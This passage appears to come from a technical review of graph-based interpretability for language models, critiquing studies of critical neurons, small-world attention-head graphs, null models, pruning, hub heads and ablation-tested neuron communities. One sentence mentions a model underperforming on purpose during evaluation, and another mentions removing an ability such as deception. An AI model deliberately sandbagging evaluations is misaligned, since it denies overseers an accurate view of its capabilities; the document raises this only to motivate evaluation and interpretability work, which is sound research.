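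Massive activations may be involved here too. The ranking uses the absolute change in activation, so a neuron with huge values can score highly even if the noise changes it by a small percentage. Most of the critical neurons are in the final step of an MLP block, called down_proj, and *House of Cards* traces massive activations to the values that enter this step. To try to rule out what they call scale outliers, Qin and colleagues repeated the test at three levels of numerical precision and got almost identical results. This makes rounding errors an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out massive activations, which would be present at all three levels.

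One of their comparisons, however, suggests that the critical neurons are not simply those with the largest activations. When they masked up to 1,000 neurons with the largest activations in each of three large models, perplexity rose only modestly. Masking the critical neurons should have caused a collapse, though averaging over tokens may have hidden them.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, grouped units by shared activity. They applied independent component analysis, which splits mixed signals into a smaller number of independent sources, to the outputs of MLP blocks. They tested GPT-2 on judging whether film reviews were positive. Masking 10 of these groups, less than 2% of the units, reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 54.4%, while masking a random 15% of units left accuracy at 90.8%.

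The size of a group did not determine its importance. In a news classification task, masking one group of 36 units reduced GPT-2's accuracy from 86.1% to 57.5%, while masking another group of 72 left it at 84.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking 10 groups reduced five of seven scores to zero, but the main results include no random masking for that model.

These studies make it less likely that finding critical units requires a correlation graph, but they don't show whether the different methods find the same units. This is easy to check for Qwen2.5. The output of down_proj has one number for each dimension of the residual stream, so researchers can compare the dimensions that Qin and colleagues' critical neurons write to with Zheng and colleagues' hubs. They should also record which of those dimensions hold massive activations.

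## Small-world attention heads

In a small-world network, a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, yet a short path joins almost any two nodes. Neuroscientists have linked stronger small-world structure in brain activity to higher scores on intelligence tests. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported a similar link for language models in *Looking Inside LLMs*, finding that models reason better when their attention heads form a more small-world graph. Like Zheng and colleagues' graph of Qwen2.5, this graph records how similar its nodes' activity is, rather than how they influence one another. But its nodes are whole attention heads, and the main result is a single score for the entire graph.

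### The small-world index

A node's clustering coefficient is the share of possible edges among its neighbours that actually exist. For a node with degree dᵢ and eᵢ edges among its neighbours, it is

Cᵢ = 2eᵢ / (dᵢ(dᵢ − 1))

The graph's clustering, C, is the average of its nodes' clustering coefficients, where a node with fewer than two neighbours counts as 0. Its global efficiency, E, is the average of 1/distance over all pairs of nodes, where distance is the number of edges on the shortest path. A pair with no path counts as 0.

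In the earlier six-node centrality example, P has edges to Q, R, S and T. Four of the six possible edges among these neighbours exist, so P's clustering coefficient is 0.67. For the whole graph, C is 0.61 and E is 0.78.

The small-world index compares both numbers with their averages in rewired graphs that keep every node's degree:

SWI = (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand)

When a graph's edges represent similar activity, they don't carry signals. A high small-world index is supposed to mean strong local clustering combined with efficient communication, but in such a graph it isn't evidence of efficient communication.

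### From query activations to edges

An attention head weights other tokens by comparing the current token's query vector with their key vectors. Huang and colleagues gave each model 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a benchmark of abstract puzzles with hidden rules. Half came from Level 1, where the rules concern the attributes of objects, and half from Level 2, where the rules are spatial. The team recorded each head's query vector at every token of the model's answer, then averaged over the tokens to get one vector per head for each question.

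To compare two heads, they first kept the directions that accounted for 99% of each head's variation across questions. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combination of one head's directions and the combination of the other's that correlate most strongly, then the next strongest pair, and so on. If the resulting correlations are ρ₁ to ρᵣ, the similarity of the two heads is

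S = Σ ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

This formula gives strong correlations extra weight. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.55, and one of 0.99 adds 2.65. A cap just below 1 prevents a perfect correlation from adding infinity.

Huang and colleagues made the most similar 25% of pairs into edges. They tried several densities and chose this one because it gave consistent comparisons across model families. A cutoff chosen that way can favour the expected pattern, so the index needs checking at other densities.

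At 25% density, the index mostly measures clustering. A quarter of the pairs are at distance 1 and the rest are at distance 2 or more, so E cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. In a rewired graph of several hundred heads, nearly any two heads that have edges share a neighbour, so E_rand is usually close to this maximum. The efficiency ratio can then barely exceed 1, so an index of 1.8 must come from clustering.

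### Later checkpoints and larger models

Huang and colleagues computed the index for seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They measured performance by the average loss per token on the correct answers, where lower is better.

| Training tokens | Level 1 loss | Level 1 index | Level 2 loss | Level 2 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.509 | 0.68 | 0.826 | 0.46 |
| 23 billion | 0.468 | 0.80 | 0.702 | 0.56 |
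| 63 billion | 0.434 | 0.80 | 0.701 | 0.56 |
| 136 billion | 0.225 | 0.81 | 0.641 | 0.81 |
| 149 billion | 0.172 | 0.83 | 0.403 | 0.85 |
| 237 billion | 0.162 | 0.98 | 0.377 | 1.00 |
| 300 billion | 0.137 | 1.01 | 0.375 | 1.19 |

In the unrounded values, every checkpoint has a lower loss and a higher index than the one before it. The ordering is also perfect across six finished models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, whose Level 1 index ranges from 0.92 for Llama-3.2-1B to 1.82 for Qwen3-14B. The probability of a perfect ordering of six models by chance is 1 in 720.

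However, training time orders the checkpoints equally well, and so does parameter count for the six models, except that the two 8B models tie. Anything that rises steadily with training and size would show the same association with reasoning. Only the two 8B models can be compared at equal size. Qwen3-8B has the lower loss and the higher index, as the claim predicts, but on Level 2 the indices are almost equal (1.600 and 1.594).

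The sizes of the changes also don't match. Pythia's Level 1 loss nearly halved between 63 and 136 billion tokens while its index rose by 0.01, but the index rose by 0.14 between 149 and 237 billion tokens, when the loss barely moved. Over the six intervals, the fall in loss and the rise in the index correlate at −0.44 on Level 1 and −0.34 on Level 2. Six intervals are too few to conclude that the relationship is negative, but they provide no evidence that the two quantities move together once the shared trend is removed.

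Most of these checkpoints are not small-world by the paper's own measure, since an index below 1 means the graph is less small-world than its rewired versions. The reported uncertainty is also hard to interpret. The first checkpoint's Level 1 index is 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.85 over three seeds. If both numbers use the same units, that variation would be larger than the whole trend.

An index that measured reasoning ability from a model's activity would help evaluators, particularly if a model might underperform on purpose. But it would have to predict performance better than parameter count and training tokens do.

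### Important heads and their communities

The team next measured which heads matter most by multiplying each head's output by a number g, set to 1, and calculating how quickly the loss changed as g changed. This gradient approximates the effect of ablating the head.

They also divided the graph into communities and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of a head's edge weight that stays within its own community. The bridge score is the edge-weighted participation coefficient. A head with 80% of its weight in its own community and 20% in one other has a core score of 0.8 and a bridge score of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32.

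In Llama-3.2-3B, 89.3% of the most important quarter of heads had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. Important heads were also more likely to have a core score above the median (49.4% against 23.8%). Anyone who looked for hubs that connect communities, as Power and colleagues did in the brain, would therefore mostly pick less important heads in this model.

In the core result, about half of all heads should score above the median, but the two percentages imply that only 30% do (0.25 × 49.4% + 0.75 × 23.8%). That requires about a fifth of all heads to tie exactly at the median, and the paper does not explain why they would. The percentages for the bridge score give the expected 50%.

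Degree could explain part of the bridge result, since Huang and colleagues did not compare heads with the same degree. By the paper's definitions, a head with no edges gets the maximum bridge score of 1 and a core score of 0. At 25% density, up to half the heads could have no edges, so a low bridge score may partly indicate only that a head has edges.

### Clustering that correlation creates

Rewiring preserves degrees, but it ignores a constraint on correlations. If signals A and B have a correlation of a, and B and C have a correlation of b, the correlation between A and C is at least

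ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

When a and b are both 0.9, this is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. If A and C are connected only through B, their correlation is 0.81. Two strong edges that share a node therefore tend to come with a third, completing a triangle and raising clustering. Rewiring moves edges without regard to this constraint, so it destroys many of these triangles.

Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, showed how large the effect can be. They simulated 100 units and connected about 10% of the pairs at random. Each unit's value depended on its own previous value, those of its neighbours, and noise. After 300 time steps, they correlated the units and built a graph from the strongest correlations, with as many edges as there were real connections. This correlation graph had a clustering of 0.236, compared with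 0.108 for the real wiring, and its paths were only slightly longer. Its small-world index, calculated with path length instead of efficiency, was 2.04, although the wiring was random.

The bias remains even with infinitely long recordings, and degree-preserving rewiring only weakened it. It generally grew as the cutoff became stricter, so it should be milder at 25% density than in the sparse graphs where Hlinka and colleagues found an index in the hundreds.

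Huang and colleagues cite Hosseini and Kesler's *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* (2013) for their rewired graphs, but that paper argues that rewiring is a poor choice for correlation networks. Hosseini and Kesler built graphs of 90 brain regions from 31 healthy young people and 28 survivors of childhood leukaemia, with edges between regions whose volumes were correlated. The small-world index was above 1 under all three null models they tried, but the difference between the groups was less stable. Healthy participants had significantly higher relative clustering under rewiring (p = 0.046), but not under the two nulls that built random correlation matrices (p = 0.151 and 0.371). Huang and colleagues' claim is also about differences, between models and between checkpoints.

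A better null would generate random correlation matrices that preserve each node's summed correlation. Masuda, Kojaku and Sano (2018) developed one in *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength*. Their method finds the most random distribution of data that preserves these sums on average, then draws samples from it and correlates them. Since the output is a correlation matrix, it satisfies the same constraint as the data. They applied the method to five data sets, using a clustering measure that needs no cutoff.

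| Data | Observed clustering | Independent noise | Null preserving summed correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on motivation | 0.284 | 0.111 | 0.503 |
| Brain scans, person 1 | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.138 |
| Brain scans, person 2 | 0.101 | 0.077 | 0.147 |
| Japanese shares | 0.413 | 0.077 | 0.613 |
| American shares | 0.328 | 0.075 | 0.508 |

All five data sets were significantly more clustered than independent noise and significantly less clustered than the stricter null. The clustering measure may contribute to this reversal because it divides by the largest correlation in the matrix, so one exceptionally strong pair lowers the observed value. The null may have no such pair.

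*Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues, 2018) introduced another measure, which discounts the correlation expected from an indirect path. On that measure, all five data sets were more clustered than under the stricter null model, four of them significantly. A clustering claim therefore depends on the measure as well as the null model.

### Do overlapping subspaces behave the same way?

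Hlinka and colleagues expected the bias to affect any similarity measure that is partly transitive, including measures on data that are not time series. *Introduction to correlation networks* likewise recommends null models for other kinds of similarity. Huang and colleagues' measure is transitive when the overlap between heads is large. Suppose each head's activity occupies 128 dimensions, and heads A and C each share 100 dimensions with head B. A and C must then share at least 72. If each shares only 60 with B, A and C may share none.

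The graph's edges are the strongest quarter of similarities, so some of the bias should carry over, but nobody has measured how much. One could measure this by keeping the model's actual residual stream, replacing the learned query weights with random ones, and repeating the whole procedure. The heads would still share inputs but would have no learned roles. If the index stayed the same, it would not be evidence of how training organized the heads.

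The number of questions also affects the canonical correlations. The paper reports a separate index for each level, so each graph apparently rests on 200 questions. Subtracting the means leaves 199 dimensions, so for two sets of 120 directions, at least 120 + 120 − 199 = 41 of the correlations must be exactly 1, even if the heads are unrelated. With 400 questions, none would have to be 1.

The paper acknowledges that its similarity measure depends on how many directions each head retains, but it does not report those numbers. This dependence could make heads with varied activity into hubs, but it would not by itself raise the index. If similarity depended only on these numbers, no edge swap would be possible, every rewired graph would equal the original, and the index would be exactly 1.

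### Layer depth

Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, and each head's query is close to a linear function of it. Canonical correlation is unaffected by differences that a reversible linear transformation can undo, so two heads that read the same directions through different weights look nearly identical. The stream also changes gradually from layer to layer, which makes heads in neighbouring layers similar.

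Depth alone could produce a high index. Suppose we take a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, like Pythia-6.9B, and connect any two heads that are at most four layers apart. About 26% of pairs then have an edge. Rewiring this graph lowers C from 0.79 to about 0.27 and raises E from 0.49 to about 0.63. The index is therefore about 2.3, higher than for any of the six real models, although the graph contains no information about what the heads do.

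Depth can explain the trend only if its influence changes with training and size. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) hints that it does. Its head-interaction graphs, which it treats as auxiliary evidence, are more broadly distributed for Qwen3-14B-Base than for smaller Qwen models, and it suggests that larger models may spread their middle stage of computation over more layers. The number of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have Level 1 indices of 1.22 and 1.59 even though both have 36 layers of 32 heads.

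Li and colleagues tested whether communities of correlated heads in Llama-3.1-8B matched the groups of four heads that share key and value weights, using a null model that holds depth fixed. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads belonged to the same community. Shuffling the group labels within each layer still gave 68.5%, so the raw figure greatly overstates the match, but the remaining gap was about 16 standard deviations. An equivalent null model for the small-world index would swap only edges that join the same pair of layers.

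### The pruning test

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and sparsity is the share set to zero. Huang and colleagues used their two scores to decide where to prune. They ranked all heads by each score and gave each head the priority

p = B(1 − C)

where B and C are here its percentile ranks for the bridge and core scores. Heads with a high p lost more weights. Layers whose heads had a high average p also lost more, including weights in their MLP blocks.

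The team combined this with two existing pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, at sparsities of 50% and 70%. Across six models, it gave lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than equal sparsity or two other ways of distributing sparsity. The reported improvement of up to 20% comes from Qwen3-8B, pruned by SparseGPT to 70% sparsity. Other gains were often smaller, such as 2% for Qwen3-14B with Wanda at the same sparsity.

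For Qwen3-8B, the team also tested the scores for heads and layers separately. The table gives perplexity at 70% sparsity.

| How sparsity was distributed | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 30.05 | 71.10 |
| Best rival method | 25.13 | 57.31 |
| Head scores only | 40.07 | 97.55 |
| Layer scores only | 30.31 | 58.29 |
| Both | 20.10 | 52.56 |

The head scores directly test the idea that heads with high core and low bridge scores deserve protection. Used alone, they performed worse than equal sparsity with both methods. They helped when combined with layer scores, so they contain some useful information, but the paper does not explain why they help only in combination. Shuffling the head scores within each layer would show whether the improvement depends on which heads are protected.

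Pruning with these scores also preserved a higher small-world index than the rival methods did. This is weak evidence that the index matters, because the method protects heads according to their place in the same kind of graph. The index also doesn't rank pruned models reliably. After ordinary SparseGPT pruning to 50%, Llama-3.2-3B had the highest index of the six models (0.84) but averaged 45.5% on seven language tasks, while Qwen3-14B averaged 57.1% with an index of 0.80.

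The link to reasoning is even weaker, because most of the evaluation measured text prediction or general language tasks. On grid puzzles, pruned Qwen3-8B more often produced a grid of the right shape when the scores guided the pruning, but the team did not report whether the answers were correct. Graphs built from school mathematics, science questions or a general exam worked about equally well for pruning. For Llama-3.2-3B, all three reduced perplexity from 70.7 to between 49 and 51.

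The practical result doesn't depend on any of this or on a null model. Using scores computed from a model's activity to help decide where to remove weights worked better than two competing methods at the same overall sparsity. To attribute the benefit to community structure, researchers would need to compare these scores with simpler ones, such as a head's degree, the number of directions it retains, or its layer.

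### Hub heads from overlapping weights

The weights themselves can also link heads, without any input text. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared the directions to which an earlier head writes with those from which a later head reads. If θ₁ to θₘ are the angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces, the projection kernel is

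PK = Σ cos² θᵢ

The measure is 0 if the subspaces have nothing in common and m if they are identical. In GPT-2 Small, each subspace has 64 dimensions within the 768-dimensional residual stream. The measure ignores how large the weights are, so a few strong directions cannot dominate it.

The team checked whether the heads with the strongest edges included the 36 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads that they had labelled with known roles. Precision averaged over all levels of recall was 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for an older measure based on the sizes of matrix products. It would be about 0.25 for a random ranking.

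The eighth head in the fifth layer stood out as a hub. Many earlier heads wrote to directions that it read, and many later heads read directions that it wrote to. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it was an identity head, which attends mainly to its own position and passes on the information there. The head's attention patterns on text confirmed this. The hub finding thus led to a correct prediction about behaviour that the team had not used to build the graph.

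Their random baseline applies to pairs of heads, not to hubs. Two random subspaces of this size have an expected overlap of 64²/768 = 5.33, and the formula in the paper gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so even a slight alignment between trained weights puts a pair far outside the random range. Wang's comparison with randomly oriented matrices had the same weakness. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution because even the type of connection closest to random has a noticeably different spread from the baseline.

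The hub scores also don't correct for layer position. A head in the second layer can receive edges from only 12 earlier heads, while one in the last layer can receive them from 132. The team decided against dividing by the number of possible incoming edges because doing so inflated the scores of early heads. A suitable baseline would be the hub scores recomputed over many random rotations of every head's subspaces, with each head kept in its layer.

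GPT-2 Small may not need this hub. The residual stream already carries information forward at each position, and Yamagiwa and colleagues raise the possibility that an identity head duplicates this. Ablating the head and comparing the damage with that from ablating other heads in its layer, including any other identity heads, would help show whether the model needs it.

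## Neuron communities tested by intervention

Yamagiwa and colleagues found a hub head but did not ablate it. Other researchers have grouped the parts of a language model and then intervened on the groups. Grouping requires as much caution as counting hubs, because common algorithms find communities in almost any graph.

### Communities in random graphs

A community is a group of nodes with more edges to one another than chance would produce. Many community detection algorithms search for the division of a graph that has the highest modularity:

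M = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the communities. L is the number of edges in the graph, l is the number inside a community, and d is the total degree of the community's nodes. The first term is the share of all edges inside the community. The second is the expected share if every node kept its degree but had random neighbours. For example, two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges. If each triangle is a community, M is 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or 0.36.

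The formula corrects a single division for chance, but an algorithm picks the best of an enormous number of divisions. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral calculated this effect for a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge. A random division into seven equal groups leaves about 8 edges inside each group, but the best division typically has about 36 per group. That division's modularity is about 0.49, higher than that of the two triangles, although the graph has no real communities. They argue that researchers must always compare a network's modularity with that of a random graph.

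*Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) tested several kinds of generated networks. Maximizing modularity produced two or more communities in every network with at least 10 nodes and in the randomized versions, so finding communities this way doesn't guarantee that they are real. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) shows that false communities in a random graph can score higher than true ones in a structured graph, so a high modularity score doesn't guarantee it either.

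The algorithms can also draw the wrong boundaries around real communities. In an example from *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, modularity maximization finds 18 communities in a network built with 30. Many algorithms have a resolution setting that controls community size, but *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) found that often no setting recovers the true division, because the method merges small communities and splits large ones.

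### Grouping neurons in Llama

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treated communities as candidates to test. Its nodes are the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Single neurons may be better nodes than researchers once assumed, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features.

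For each of about 10 million prompts, Shilov and colleagues estimated every neuron's influence on the model's top prediction for the next token:

a = | h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and p is the probability of the predicted token. For each prompt, the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers were kept, which is 150 of 430,080 neurons.

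Two neurons have an edge if they appear together on these lists far more often than their separate frequencies predict. Suppose two neurons each appear on the lists for 1% of 10 million prompts. By chance, they would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. The team required an excess of at least eight standard deviations, or about 1,250 joint appearances in this example. This null model keeps neurons from becoming hubs merely because they appear on many lists. Kendiukhov's Geneformer graph lacked this correction.

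The team then ran the Leiden algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to improve a score. They replaced modularity with a score that keeps neurons together roughly when the average edge weight among them exceeds a chosen resolution. They pooled results from six resolutions, removed 17 "always on" neurons that were influential for more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

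### Necessity and sufficiency

A neuron community is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only the community remains. Shilov and colleagues tested for both on new prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token, in some or all of the community's layers.

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required change in the prediction |
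|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The change is a KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities stay the same. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means it fell to about 82%. The layer test is essential because any group of neurons would look sufficient in layers that the prediction didn't depend on.

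At one resolution, 5,281 communities passed all three tests on at least 10 new prompts, but that threshold is easy to meet with almost 9 million prompts. Coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one community from any of the six resolutions passed, is more informative. It was 10.3% when a community had to pass in at least one layer, 8.7% when a single community had to pass across at least four layers together, and 3.3% when it had to pass across at least 12.

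A community could pass in any of several sets of layers, so it had extra chances to pass by luck. To measure this effect, the team shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and the layers it spanned. In a smaller run, the real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.91%. The grouping therefore matters, but random groups of influential neurons still reached almost a third of the real communities' coverage. Some of these random groups probably pass because they contain one neuron that is important by itself.

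When the team chose neurons by activation instead of estimated influence, the communities covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. Correlation graphs may have the same problem, because they also group units by activity alone.

The successful communities often have narrow, recognizable jobs.

| Function | Neurons | End of prompt | Top prediction | After removal |
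|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an" | 6 | "services play an" | essential (75%) | crucial (33%) |
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Plural "-s" | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are (13%) | leaders (53%) |
| Copying a name | 7 | "should check the" | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
| Multiplication | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |

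Shilov and colleagues checked the "an" community most thoroughly. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed, 99.7% ended in "an". They also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the community passed. Removing the community's six neurons changed the predictions by a median of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in their layers, changed the predictions by a median of 0.053.

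Removing every neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones changed the predictions by 3.15, less than removing the community alone did. This may be because other neurons in these layers promote words that don't fit after "an", and the community normally outweighs them.

### Which members can go?

A necessary group can have members that are individually unnecessary. To look for such members, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the "an" community on 100 prompts, setting the other neurons in its layers to zero except for the always-on ones.

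Removing any one of the six members left the average change in prediction between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six present. When only the strongest member, a neuron in layer 14, was left, the change was 0.68, compared with 4.56 when none were left. Other members could replace it: two neurons from layers 5 and 12 brought the change down to about 0.2 without it. The team calls this "redundant voting". Ablating the members one at a time would have missed the group, as with Qin and colleagues' critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

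The copying community is much less redundant. Removing one of its seven neurons, in layer 23, raised the average change from 0.05 to 7.37.

Shilov and colleagues also tested every subset of the plural and "there is/are" communities. For plurals, their plots highlight the subsets that keep two particular neurons, in layers 0 and 1. For "there is/are", they highlight the subsets that keep one neuron in layer 19. This identifies influential neurons but doesn't show that the model needs them, because the plot for "an" highlights the replaceable neuron in layer 14 in the same way.

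The "an" neurons share a function, while the copying community depends so heavily on one neuron that the other six may add little. A community can pass the necessity and sufficiency tests in either case, so researchers need to ablate subsets of its neurons before calling it a unit.

### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) started from 46 known tasks instead of an unlabelled graph. The tasks covered four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

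Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". A neuron's score was the difference in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. For each task, the team selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

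The average overlap between two tasks, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared about 23% of their selected neurons, and two tasks in different domains shared about 6%. That 6% is well above the 0.1% that two random selections would share, so the domains are far from fully separate.

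The team then built a graph with tasks as nodes and used an algorithm to divide it into four clusters. The number of clusters was set in advance, so it isn't a finding, but the clusters matched the four domains well, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clusters based on the wording or meaning of the prompts scored at most 0.39.

Han and colleagues tested the neurons' function by selecting them on one task and intervening during another, replacing their activations with values from the paired prompt (counterfactual ablation). Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

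Formal reasoning dominates the first average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and so 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. If each domain counts equally, the average fall is 19.1 points. Several formal tasks are also closely related, such as addition in digits and addition in words. Neurons shared between those two are weaker evidence of a formal reasoning system than neurons shared between arithmetic and code.

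The team repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. Each cell of the table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Six models, counterfactual | Qwen, counterfactual | Qwen, mean | Qwen, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 / 3.0 | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
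| Language | 20.4 / 0.5 | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 / 4.1 | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within the domain, so the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of replacement value. But the size of the damage varied by method. Mean ablation of physical reasoning neurons caused a drop of only 1.8 points, compared with 14.9 for counterfactual ablation. Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual values mislead the model because they come from a prompt with a different answer. The smaller figures are a better guide to how much the model loses when the neurons' information is removed. The result is least certain for social reasoning, where the difference averaged over six models was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

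The specialization also weakens as more neurons are selected, so the degree of separation depends on a cutoff, as a hub count does. Ablating the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, instead of the top 0.1%, lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

As a control, the team analysed GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but fails most of the reasoning tasks. Its selected neurons separated language from everything else but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the method finds domains regardless of what a model can do, though GPT-2 Small also differs from the other models in size and training.

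### Communities that did not help fine-tuning

The nodes in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) are much larger. Each is a whole weight matrix in Llama, Llama-Chat or Vicuna, such as the one that computes a layer's attention queries.

The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 which of 53 cognitive skills the questions in 174 datasets required. They then pruned a model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix remained. From these two results they built a skill profile for each matrix, and they made a graph in which strong edges connected matrices with similar profiles. They used the Louvain algorithm, the predecessor of Leiden, to divide this graph into communities.

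The communities had significantly different mixtures of skills, but this was almost guaranteed because the edges already reflected similarity in skills. A fairer test used a separate graph of the skills, and that graph's communities matched standard categories such as memory and social cognition about as well as random groups would.

Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on datasets that matched a community's skills. If the model handled those skills in that community, training only the community's matrices should have worked better than training an equal number of others. Doing so changed the weights more but gave no higher accuracy, and training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. The communities therefore did not predict which matrices to fine-tune.

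This result is weaker evidence against specialization than it may seem. The random matrices were of the same type as the community's and only one or two layers away, so they may have been able to learn nearly the same things. Validation used 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. Fine-tuning also measures where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where the model already performs that skill. Ablating the communities would directly test where the model performs it.

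These results may differ from Han and colleagues' partly because the nodes differ in size. One weight matrix holds the weights for thousands of neurons, and neurons from different domains often occupy the same layers. In Li and Subramani's circuits, too, neurons were much more specific to a task than whole MLP blocks.

### From a group to a mechanism

Interventions turn a claim about a graph into a claim about the model. Tests of the "an" community showed three things that can't be inferred from the edges alone. Six neurons affect a particular behaviour, they account for most of what six layers contribute to it, and the community rarely passes the test on other prompts.

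The six neurons are sufficient, however, only with help from all of the attention heads and the MLP neurons in the other 26 layers, which Shilov and colleagues left working during the test. The copying community needs even more help, because MLP neurons cannot fetch "Delta" from earlier in the text and an attention head must have brought them the information. Shilov and colleagues suggest that induction heads may do this but have not tested it.

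The tests also don't show how the members work together. Early neurons could prepare the input for later ones, or all the neurons could push the residual stream in the same direction. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing the early neurons to see whether the later ones change, and by comparing the directions in which the neurons write. The redundancy of the "an" community fits the second explanation better, but it doesn't rule out some dependence between members.

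Amplifying a group of features tests whether it can push the model towards an answer that the prompt doesn't call for, which can add to the evidence from removing groups. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped sparse autoencoder features that were active together across layers, then removed the groups related to a prompt and amplified unrelated ones. Only a few groups had large causal effects for most of the concepts and relations tested.

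The main limitation for safety is coverage. Shilov and colleagues found no qualifying community for about 90% of prompts. A language model classified 42.3% of the communities from one resolution as completing common phrases and only 3.7% as handling retrieval or computation. The "an" community is almost as selective as removing a dangerous ability would require, but it serves a grammatical rule, for which relevant prompts are easy to collect. For an ability such as deception, researchers would first have to decide which prompts are relevant.

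## Motifs in gene circuits and deep networks

The communities in Shilov and colleagues' work differed in size and wiring, and each needed its own tests. A motif, by contrast, is a small pattern of edges that recurs throughout a graph, with different nodes each time. If a network's computations were built from a few such patterns, anyone who understood the patterns would understand much of the network. This idea became popular in biology, and researchers later applied it to artificial neural networks.

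### Counting patterns

In *Network Motifs* (2002), Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues searched for patterns of three and four nodes in networks of genes, neurons, species, electronic components and web pages. In their gene networks, an edge runs from one gene to another if the first gene's protein controls the second gene. Three of their patterns recur in later work.

| Pattern | Edges |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward loop | X→Y, X→Z, Y→Z |
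| Bi-fan | X→Z, X→W, Y→Z, Y→W |
| Diamond (also called bi-parallel) | X→Y, X→Z, Y→W, Z→W |

They counted each pattern in the real network and in up to 1,000 rewired versions, in which every node kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. The z-score expresses the difference in standard deviations:

z = (N_real − N_random) / σ_random

N_real is the count in the real network, N_random is the average count in the rewired networks, and σ_random is the standard deviation of the rewired counts. The *E. coli* gene network has 424 nodes, 519 edges and 40 feed-forward loops. Its rewired versions averaged 7 feed-forward loops, with a standard deviation of 3. These rounded numbers give a z-score of 11, while the published value is 10.

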